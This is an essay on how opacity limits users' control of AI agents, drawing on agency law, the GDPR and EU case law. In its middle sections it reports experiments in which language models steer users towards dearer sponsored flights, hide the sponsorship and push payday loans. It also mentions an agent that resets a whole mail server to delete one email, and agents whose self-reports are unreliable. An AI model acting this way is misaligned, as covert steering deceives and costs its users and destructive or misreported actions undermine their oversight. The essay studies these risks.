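# Algorithmic opacity and the control of AI agents: what a right to an explanation can and cannot supply

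## Principals, agents and the kinds of opacity

An AI agent is software, usually a language model connected to tools and a memory, that takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. An agent can book flights, for example, whereas a chatbot only suggests an itinerary. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to do tasks such as ordering groceries or reserving a table. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from copilots, which produce content on request, to autopilots, which act.

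People who hand over a task in this way usually cannot see what determines how it is done. One company may have built the model, another may run it, and a third may have given it instructions that the user never reads. A system is opaque when someone affected by it cannot learn how or why it behaves as it does. One proposed remedy is a right to an explanation, a legal entitlement to learn how an automated system works or why it reached a particular decision. Whether such a right would give people control over the agents that act for them depends a good deal on what "control" means, and lawyers had settled on a meaning long before software existed.

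### Agency in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the American common law of agency. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts widely treat the Restatement as authoritative, although it is not a statute. Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of their own.

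An official comment on § 1.01, quoted in Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), divides the right of control into three capacities. Throughout the relationship, the principal must be able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the arrangement by revoking the agent's authority. A principal who cannot find out what the agent did can still give instructions, but cannot assess its performance and so has little basis for deciding whether to dismiss it. The legal standard is modest, however. According to another passage of the same comment, which Kolt quotes, control will be incomplete in practice because no agent is an automaton. The fair comparison for an AI agent is therefore a lawyer or a broker, whose mind the client cannot read either, rather than a perfectly obedient tool.

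Four of a legal agent's duties matter most here.

The duty of loyalty (§ 8.01) requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. A property broker breaches this duty by steering a buyer towards the house that earns the broker a higher commission. Desai and Riedl explain that no principal can spell out every wish in advance, and that the duty makes up for this.

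The duty of obedience (§ 8.09) requires the agent to stay within the authority granted and to follow lawful instructions. Authority extends to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to spend the money, given the urgency and the lack of direction. Most instructions to an AI agent give no more direction than the manager's did.

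The duty of care (§ 8.08) requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and it requires more of agents with special skills.

The duty of disclosure (§ 8.11) comes closest to a right to an explanation. The agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that it knows or should know, if it knows that the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. Kolt adds that agents must disclose their own breaches and bear the burden of showing that they disclosed enough. The agent must disclose these facts without being asked, so the principal can learn of them without first suspecting anything.

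None of these duties binds an AI agent. A comment on § 1.04 classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", incapable of being principals or agents. Kolt reads the comment's qualifier "at present" as leaving room for a different rule later, and reports that legal scholars disagree on the point. Desai and Riedl see a deeper mismatch, because software cannot consent to a relationship and is not deterred, as human agents are, by the threat of lost pay or punitive damages.

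Agency law is still a useful standard for judging AI agents. Kolt uses it to find problems, and Desai and Riedl use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that current AI agents cannot fulfil any of the four duties.

### The economists' wider problem

Economists use "principal" and "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. A principal-agent problem arises whenever one party relies on another whose interests differ and who knows more about the work, even without mutual consent or a fiduciary duty. Shareholders and company directors are a standard case in economics, although the Restatement says that no "true agency" exists between them. AI agents easily meet the economic definition, but not the legal one.

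Economists call the damage agency costs. Kolt includes both the losses that follow when the agent's behaviour departs from the principal's goals and the expense of structuring and monitoring the agent's work. Much of this comes from unequal information. Before hiring, a job candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does. After the work is done, the employer may still struggle to tell whether the employee did it well, because direct monitoring is expensive and performance measures mislead. Both problems grow as tasks become more complex and involve more discretion. The principal can't solve them by checking every step, because delegating would then save little.

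Kolt finds the same two gaps with AI agents. A firm may not be able to tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business task, or afterwards whether it did so well or ethically.

The analogy is weaker on differing interests. An employee shirks for their own comfort, whereas AI agents, as Cheong and colleagues note, have no self-interest of this kind. Their behaviour can diverge from the user's wishes for other reasons. The user may have left something out of the goal. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online business at a profit through ethically dubious practices, which, unlike profit, are not easy to measure. The agent may also serve the interests of a company that shaped it and earns money from what it recommends. The software can then work exactly as its makers intended and still serve its user badly.

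### Who shapes an AI agent

Cheong and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks an agent to book a flight home that arrives before their daughter's recital, and to move a dentist's appointment if it clashes with the flight. The parent's request is one sentence long, and several other parties have already influenced what happens next.

The model trainer sets the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds to text. The host runs the model on its servers and applies its own serving policies, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The application developer builds the harness, the surrounding program that feeds the model its context, stores its memory and lets it call tools. The developer also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users rarely see. The tools here are a flight search, a calendar and an airline's website, and each returns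 text that the model processes together with the parent's request. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or a different company can fill each.

Outsiders can bribe or persuade a human agent, but they cannot reach inside the agent's reasoning. Cheong and colleagues argue that the companies behind an AI agent's model do determine its reasoning, through training and filtering. Even a stranger can interfere by hiding instructions in a page the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. In their view, no single party in the stack fits the role of legal agent, and control is spread across weights, prompts, filters and tools that the user can neither observe nor change. The argument that opacity leaves users without control starts from this view.

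Instructions from so many sources are bound to conflict, and OpenAI has published rules for settling these conflicts in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version says that models should obey both users and developers, except in certain categories of request that call for refusal or a restricted answer. When instructions conflict, models should follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should give priority to the higher one.

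UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user, followed by guidelines. Root and system rules are hard limits that neither developers nor users can override, most of them prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risk, physical harm or lawbreaking. One of these rules blocks a user's request for help with a bomb. Defaults sit lower and apply until someone asks for something else. The model will generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request outranks the policy against abuse. Context alone can change the default tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity.

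The labels have changed over time, but developers ranked above users in an earlier version too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with the model ignoring untrusted data by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the update of 18 August 2026, which concerned teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's limits, and list no change to the ranking.

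For the parent booking a flight, this means the developer's system prompt outranks the request. If the developer has told the model to offer only partner airlines and the parent wants the cheapest seat on any airline, the developer's instruction takes precedence. Under the Restatement, a human agent may also serve more than one principal, but only with the informed consent of all of them, which a parent who has never seen the system prompt can hardly have given. The order of precedence is public, but the developer's instructions usually are not.

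OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but other companies also build on its models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the document describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers.

### Where opacity comes from

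In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of the models. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the legal scholar Chesterman makes nearly the same distinctions, which he calls proprietary, complex and natural opacity, and considers what courts can do about each.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity for a court to deal with. A company that withholds its system prompt, or its commission agreement with an airline, knows what they contain, and a judge can order it to hand them over, though judges do not always choose to. Chesterman recounts an American case about COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The trial judge ruled out probation after the program gave the defendant a high risk score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because other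 factors supported it. It did not give the defendant access to the program's workings, but it required a written warning about the program's secrecy and limited accuracy to accompany its future use.

Even after the documents are disclosed, most people lack the expertise to understand much of them. Courts and governments have long handled this by calling in experts, and Chesterman sees no new problem for law in it. That view may be too optimistic about consumers, since an expert's fee makes sense in a large lawsuit but not in a dispute over one airline ticket.

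Both methods fail because of the model's complexity. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain. A court could order a trainer to hand over a model's weights, but it would receive the whole mechanism as numbers, with no statement of reasons. Chesterman concludes that such systems may need new forms of explanation, or that people must accept some machine decisions without an explanation or keep some decisions away from machines.

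He does not think this sort of opacity always matters. Regulators can approve a drug based on clinical trials even when nobody knows quite how it works. A person could judge an AI agent by its results in the same way, provided they are visible. The parent can see whether the flight lands before the recital, but not whether a cheaper one was available.

AI agents add another source of opacity because knowledge about them is spread across a supply chain. The trainer knows what went into the model but perhaps not what the developer told it to do. The developer knows the system prompt but may not know why the model responded to it as it did, and only the flight-search company knows how it orders its listings. Cheong and colleagues point out that some contributors never learn how others used their work. They add that a single harmful output could result from careless testing, a risk that a company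 knowingly took, or a calculated trade-off to prevent some greater harm, and that outsiders can hardly tell these causes apart without internal logs and developer prompts.

A court order only partly helps with dispersal. If the claimant knows which companies to name, the order can make each one produce what it holds, but no company can produce a log that nobody kept, or explain how the parts worked together if none of them ever understood it.

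### Kinds of explanation

"Explanation" can mean several things, and a law that grants one of them need not grant the others. An explanation may concern a whole system, such as what data it uses, what its makers built it to favour, and who pays for placement in its results. It may also concern one decision, such as why the agent chose the 14:10 departure over the 12:30. Accurate and complete general information about the system may not explain that choice. A satisfactory explanation of the choice can also hide a pattern that shows up only across thousands of bookings.

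Desai and Riedl separate explanations that come after an act, which help to deal with an agent's mistakes, from explanations that come before it, which they present as a new option for AI agents. With an ordinary credit-scoring model, there is no individual decision to explain until the model has produced a score, so an earlier explanation can only describe the system in general. But an agent that works from a plan can show its next step, with a reason, while the user still has time to object. For example, it can show that it is about to buy a non-refundable fare because no other fare arrives before six. Once the agent has paid, this information helps only if the purchase is reversible or someone will compensate the user.

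A post-hoc explanation is an account of a system's output produced after the fact, either by a separate method or by the system itself. Its value depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what caused the output. A plausible explanation unrelated to the cause could reassure a user just as well.

### Principals and decision subjects

The person who receives an explanation may be the agent's principal, like a parent who sends an agent to book a flight. The parent chose the agent, gave it the task, can stop using it, and wants to know whether it is working for the family or for an airline.

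Suppose an employer's screening algorithm rejects a woman's job application. Chesterman describes a system of this kind at Amazon, which had learned from ten years of data to rate women's applications lower than men's. The company had to shut it down. The applicant is a decision subject, someone about whom a system makes or shapes a decision. She did not choose the software and cannot instruct or dismiss it. She needs to know whether the decision was lawful and accurate, and how to challenge it. The algorithm's loyalty is not at issue, because nobody claimed that it acted on her behalf.

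One system can have people in both positions. The employer that uses the screening algorithm is its deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own business. If the algorithm is part of an AI agent that runs the hiring, the employer is also that agent's principal, and may understand the agent no better than the applicant does.

Talking to a system does not make someone its principal either. In a case that Desai and Riedl recount, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to pay it. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and lost. The chatbot was working for the airline even though the customer typed the questions.

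Most existing legal rights to an explanation belong to people in the job applicant's position. But the parent who needs a flight booked wants a way to check on a helper, and a statute written for the applicant may give the parent nothing.

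## The argument that opacity leaves users without control of their AI agents

A user can type instructions to an agent and close the window when dissatisfied. The argument from opacity holds that these abilities alone give the user little control, because using them well takes knowledge that the companies behind the agent have and the user lacks.

1. Controlling an agent means being able to choose it, instruct it, monitor it, correct it and sanction it.
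2. Each of these abilities depends on knowing what the agent does, why, and on whose instructions.
3. Users of commercial AI agents cannot find out enough about any of this.
4. They therefore have the outward form of control without much of its substance.

This definition of control is wider than the one in the Restatement's comment, which covers assessing, instructing and dismissing an agent. It adds choice and sanction, which come from economics, where the principal needs protection before hiring an agent and after a failure as well as during the work. Kolt sorts the standard remedies into the same stages, with incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. He doubts that any of them will work well on AI agents.

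### What each part of control requires

Someone choosing a surgeon or a broker relies on signals that others have built up over decades, such as licences, professional codes and insurers who price the cost of errors. Cheong and colleagues find nothing comparable for AI agents. Developers use benchmarks to build and rank models, but a buyer cannot learn from a high score on a coding test what counts as competent conduct in booking travel. The score may not even predict what the agent will do on its next run. Their paper cites a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents by Rabanser and colleagues, in which 18 months of gains in accuracy had brought no matching gain in reliability. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Cost is also uncertain. In another study that Cheong and colleagues cite, the amount of text a coding agent processed, which somebody had to pay for,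 varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task.

Better testing would narrow those gaps, but it would do less to reveal who pays the company behind the agent. A buyer comparing two shopping assistants cannot see that one earns a commission from a particular shop unless the assistant's provider discloses it, and the commission may matter more to the buyer than a small difference in accuracy.

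Instructions also never cover everything. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not say which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market the goods. A human agent would be bound by duties of obedience and loyalty when filling these gaps. AI agents will need to exercise the same discretion, but Kolt does not see them as loyal by default, which he finds unsurprising because profit-making companies build them. Those companies can fill the gaps in advance, through training or the system prompt. Stocker and Lehr call parties who steer an agent in this way without the user's knowledge "shadow principals".

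Some of this steering is desirable. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user would be dangerous, because it would ignore the provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to. Nobody has a good complaint against a hidden instruction to refuse help with fraud. But a user who cannot see the instructions sees only what the agent does or fails to do, and so cannot tell whether it is following a safety rule or a rule meant to increase sales. The user also cannot tell either of these from a mistake. Leading models miss more of a user's constraints as the number of constraints grows, so an agent that ignores a stated preference may have followed a higher-ranking instruction or may simply have missed the preference.

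Monitoring would help to separate these cases if it were practical. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene in time. A user can't supervise each step of an agent that works faster than the user can read. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something circular in relying on people to check systems meant to outperform people. A second AI agent could monitor the first. Kolt thinks this is promising but dangerous, because the monitor is open to the same failures as the first agent, and people who trust it may stop checking for themselves. Agents can also create further agents to help them, and it is unsettled whether those should report to the user or only to the agent that created them. Asking the agent what it did is the easiest check, but agents'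 reports about themselves are unreliable.

To correct an agent, the user needs to know why it went wrong. Suppose the agent booked an expensive flight. If it misread the request, a clearer request will fix the problem. If the system prompt made it favour the airline, a clearer request may not help, and the user cannot edit the prompt. If the preference came from training, even the developer who wrote the prompt may be unable to remove it. The user also needs to know the cause in time to act. Cheong and colleagues retell a case from a study by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

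The last means of control is sanctions, which Kolt divides into ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal penalties such as a damaged reputation. Legal and informal penalties do not deter software, because robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", as Lemley and Casey put it in a line Kolt quotes. Programming an agent to value its own money would make things worse. As the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out, the agent would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Users can still dismiss an agent. A consumer loses very little by doing so, although a firm that has built its operations around the agent may lose a great deal. But a user has no reason to dismiss an agent that seems to be doing well, and the replacement may run on the same model.

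Most of the argument therefore depends on monitoring. Users who could reliably tell when an agent had served them badly could learn which agents to choose, correct the bad ones and drop those that did not improve, even without knowing how any of them worked. The factual question is whether agents can serve users badly without the users noticing.

### Experiments with hidden sponsorship

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when a company's interest conflicts with a user's, which had become a practical question because OpenAI had recently begun putting advertisements into ChatGPT. They set up 23 models from seven families as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested favouring certain airlines, on whose tickets the company earned a commission, but the wording let a model decline without disobeying. A user then asked for a flight,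 and the model could choose between one from an ordinary airline and one from a sponsor at nearly twice the price. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias towards a brand would not distort the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

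In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative that the user had not asked for, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so essentially every time. Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge what the responses included. They found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, and the newer commercial models almost always gave the sponsored flight's price. However, averaged over all models and conditions, 65 per cent of the responses that brought up a sponsored flight did not mention the sponsorship. The table compares five models on the two experiments.

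| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight (range across conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The model that did best for users on price was the worst of the five at disclosing the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues call the omission concealment. That term may imply more intent than the data can show, since a model might omit the sponsorship because nothing prompted it to mention it, but the user is equally uninformed either way.

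They also looked at what moved the models. They varied the commission (1, 10 or 20 per cent) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000) and fitted a logistic model, in which the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation are

α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission rate × dearer price.

Here α is a model's baseline leaning towards the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to what the extra cost means for this user, and γ its sensitivity to what the company earns. Baselines were moderate to high for almost all the models. Most also responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. So a mild hint in the system prompt tilted them towards the sponsored flight largely regardless of what the company stood to gain. Wu and colleagues caution, however, that models already recommending the sponsored flight almost every time had little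 room to react to a higher commission.

Even an attentive user would miss some of the patterns, because each user sees only their own recommendations. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users whose requests suggested a privileged occupation, and 49 per cent of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged.

The damage was worse in a test with payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders where the user's benefit required it. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans, while every other model tested did so in at least 60 per cent of trials.

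Wu and colleagues tested whether a user could correct such an agent by instructing it to act only in the customer's interest. Many models became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, although their recommendation rates often stayed well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend it, often doing so in more than 90 per cent of trials.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) later repeated the experiments on twelve models, with more encouraging results. A thirty-token prompt (about two dozen words) asking for a comparison table removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model. The prompt works even if the user does not know that a hidden instruction exists, which counts against the view that control requires seeing inside the system. Asking for a specific output may work where a general appeal to loyalty fails because it leaves the model less discretion. But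 the remedy only helps people who think of using it and who read the table before the agent buys anything. The replication also makes an exception for harmful sponsored products such as the loans, where protection matters most.

Users may not notice the steering without prompting. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational agent built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time with the search engine, barely more than if they had picked at random, and 61.2 per cent of the time with the agent. The vast majority of those using the agent noticed no promotion,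 and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10 per cent detected it. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, a participant who took one did not necessarily end up with a worse book. Salvi and colleagues measured influence, and the flight experiments show a case in which following it costs the user money. Neither study shows how often real companies give such instructions, because the researchers set up the sponsorship themselves in both. Wu and colleagues add that they tested models with little more than a prompt, and that tools and memory could change the results. The companies have since replaced several of these models. Still, the experiments show that a company could steer its users with a sentence or two in a system prompt, and that most users would not notice.

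### A loss too small to look for

A hypothetical example shows why even a suspicious user might not investigate. Someone asks an agent to buy a record player for no more than $200. The agent buys one from a partner shop for $185, although another shop is selling the same model for $150. Because the purchase is within the limit and the record player works, the user sees no sign of having paid an extra $35.

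The user could have checked the price elsewhere. Suppose that checking takes $10 worth of the user's time and that the agent steers one purchase in five. A check then saves $35 one time in five, or $7 on average, but costs $10 every time. A sensible user will therefore not check, and will lose an average of $7 per purchase.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. If a check costs $10 and steering loses the user $35, checking is worthwhile once the agent steers more than about 29 per cent of purchases. If it steered as often as GPT-5.1 chose the sponsored flight, half the time, a check would save $17.50 on average, well above its cost. At Claude 4.5 Opus's 28 per cent, it would save $9.80, just under its cost. Frequent steering therefore gives users a reason to check, and a provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny would keep the overcharge small and occasional. A cheaper check also gives users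 more reason to check. If asking for a comparison table and glancing at it took $2 of the user's time, checking would be worthwhile even if the agent steered only one purchase in five.

That assumes the user knows the rate of steering, which a real user would not. Ten checks to estimate it would cost $100, and if one purchase in five were steered, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance that all ten checks found no steering.

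Over 100,000 such purchases, users would lose $700,000, but checking every purchase would cost them $1 million. No individual user has a reason to investigate, although someone investigating on behalf of all users would need to check only a small sample. The example therefore shows that users acting one at a time will not control the agent, even when each of them is careful and could find the evidence with a short search. It does not show that nobody can control the agent.

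### Human agents are opaque too

A lawyer might reply that human agents are opaque too, since clients cannot read a broker's mind. People often hire agents for knowledge they lack themselves, and Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that the principal can therefore never hope to check the work completely. Under the Restatement, too, a principal's control is expected to be incomplete. The record-player example would work just as well with a personal shopper who took a secret commission. An argument that opacity alone destroys control would prove far too much, because it would also imply that hardly anyone controls their lawyer.

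The usual answer is that a human agent has something to lose. A personal shopper caught taking commissions may have to repay them and may lose clients and a career. According to Cheong and colleagues, agency law turns the agent's self-interest, which is the source of the problem, into the means of enforcement. Clients can trust a person whose mind they cannot read because that person has reasons to behave well when nobody is watching. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake, so it lacks those reasons.

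This answer is correct about the software, but it leaves out the firms behind AI agents. Many human agents have little to lose personally, and the people who deal with them rely on the firm that employs them. Kolt notes in passing that corporations, like machines, cannot go to prison, and that the companies producing AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents to take that into account. Wu and colleagues similarly concede that a platform depends on users having a good experience, so its owner must weigh the income from sponsored recommendations against the users they might drive away.

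In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the case about the airline's mistaken chatbot, the law held the firm responsible. It made no difference that the chatbot had nothing to forfeit, because the airline had to honour what the chatbot had promised. Nobody had to explain why the model had produced the wrong answer, because the customer knew that the airline's refusal to pay contradicted what the chatbot had told him.

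For many failures, then, the provider's stake can serve the same purpose as a human agent's own stake. Kolt argues that incentives are the wrong tool for AI agents because they often fail through lack of competence rather than lack of motivation. This is less worrying when the incentives apply to the provider. A company whose agent books the wrong flight or wipes a mail server has a strong commercial reason to fix it, because customers notice and leave.

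The record-player buyer is in a weaker position than the Air Canada customer. The buyer's receipt shows $185, which is under the $200 limit, and nothing on it contradicts what the agent said. The overcharge earns the provider a commission and cannot hurt its reputation if nobody knows about it. The cases that worry Cheong and colleagues most include favouring commercial partners, using customers' data to train competing models and quietly slowing the service for those who pay less. In these cases, the provider has the assets and reputation, but it also has a conflict of interest.

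A brokerage firm can face the same temptation, so the difference between human and AI agents is partly legal. The duty of loyalty forbids a broker from taking secret commissions, but it does not bind an AI agent, and it is not obvious that the company behind the agent owes the user a similar duty. The number of companies also matters, because Air Canada was a single, obvious defendant, while the several companies behind a user's own agent can plausibly blame one another.

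The scale of a popular AI agent makes a hidden bias more harmful but also easier to detect. A dishonest personal shopper cheats a few dozen clients, while a sales instruction in a popular agent reaches everyone who uses it. But a few dozen test purchases through that agent can reveal a bias that affects millions of people, whereas the same number made through personal shoppers would reveal little about personal shoppers in general. The findings may no longer apply once the provider changes the agent's prompt.

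Once the provider's role is considered, the argument can no longer rest on the claim that AI agents escape control because no one can read their reasoning. People have never been able to read their human agents' reasoning, and they have managed without it. A narrower complaint remains, about small losses that profit the provider and that no single user has reason to look for. The information that would expose them is fairly ordinary: what the system prompt says about partner shops, who pays a commission, and what the other shops were charging. The provider has the first two in its files, and the other shops' prices were on the open web at the time of the purchase.

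## Explanation rights in law and the case for them

Any right the record-player buyer has to demand the facts that would have exposed the overcharge depends on laws written for other people, such as loan applicants, job candidates and workers locked out by a platform. The European Union has gone furthest in working out what these people may ask.

### What the GDPR provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to volunteer certain information, and Article 15 lets the person concerned ask for it. Under all three, a controller that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must disclose this and supply "meaningful information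 about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A controller may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

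These conditions let a lender avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes, or by buying its scores from another firm, which can then say that it made no decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is itself an Article 22 decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. A letter in the papers of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), adds that this remains so even when a human makes the final decision. The applicant can therefore question the company that knows how the score was produced. Without this rule, the bank would have to explain the decision while the agency held the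 knowledge needed to do so. Knowledge about an AI agent is similarly divided among several companies.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether any of this amounted to a right to have a decision explained. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but in none of the four articles. A recital helps courts interpret a regulation but does not itself create a duty.

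Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people only a "right to be informed" about a system in general. Article 22's list of minimum safeguards does not include an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the reference to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests a forecast more than an account of a decision already made. Wachter and her co-authors criticized the regulation for lacking precise language and explicit safeguards, and warned that its protection might prove weak as a result.

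Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that this person needs it to use their other rights. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining its decisions, because someone who knows how a system turns inputs into outputs, and which inputs it had, can work out why it decided as it did. This argument works well for a short scoring formula but poorly for a language model, whose developers can know every input and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

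Mostowy (2022) reached the same conclusion through Article 22, arguing that the right to contest a decision implies a right to an explanation afterwards, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Due process would require the same of a court or a public authority. However, *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article mainly about the EU's AI Act, still describes it as contested whether the GDPR contains a true right to explanation, and reads Articles 13 to 15 primarily as rights to information.

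### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information she received showed very good credit standing.

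An Austrian court held in October 2019 that this did not enable CK to understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction about her. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, saying the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to tell her.

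The expert said the agency would have to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought only disclosure on this scale would let anyone verify the explanation. It worried that otherwise a controller could send people false information and the right of access would be useless.

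The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this duty. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender could say that it would have accepted the application if the applicant had missed two fewer payments.

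This largely supports Selbst and Powles's functional reading and Mostowy's point about contestation. In the Court's view, the main purpose of the information is to let people state their position on a decision and challenge it, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK is entitled to an account of what actually happened, in terms she can understand, but she may still be unable to check whether it is true. The Court did require the agency to explain why the information it had sent her conflicted with its assessment, if the Austrian court found that it did.

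The agency had cited trade secrecy as its reason for saying so little. Austrian law supported this by generally denying access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A controller that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. This procedure does not make a complex system easier to explain.

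*Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, notes that the Court left open what makes information meaningful, and borrows standards from computer science and American agencies to fill the gap. The gap is small for the simplest models, but the choice of standard matters a great deal for the models inside AI agents.

### The Dutch draft on opaque models

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on draft guidance about the right to an explanation from 21 April to 26 May 2026. In CPDP's workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP gave the growing use of language models in workplace software as one reason for the project and said it planned to publish the guidance later that year. The draft is not binding, but the AP enforces the GDPR.

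The draft asks organisations for two explanations, according to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. They should provide a general explanation without waiting for a request, usually before any decision, covering the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they should provide a specific one covering the person's own data, the weight of each factor in their case, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the outcome. The AP also wants plain wording. In an example from the draft, reported in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a lender attributes a rejection to a high score for "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The AP would have the lender write that the size of the requested loan had the most impact.

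How much of this is feasible depends on the model, and the draft arranges models along a scale. At the easy end, PPC Land reports, the AP puts a formula for house prices in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres.

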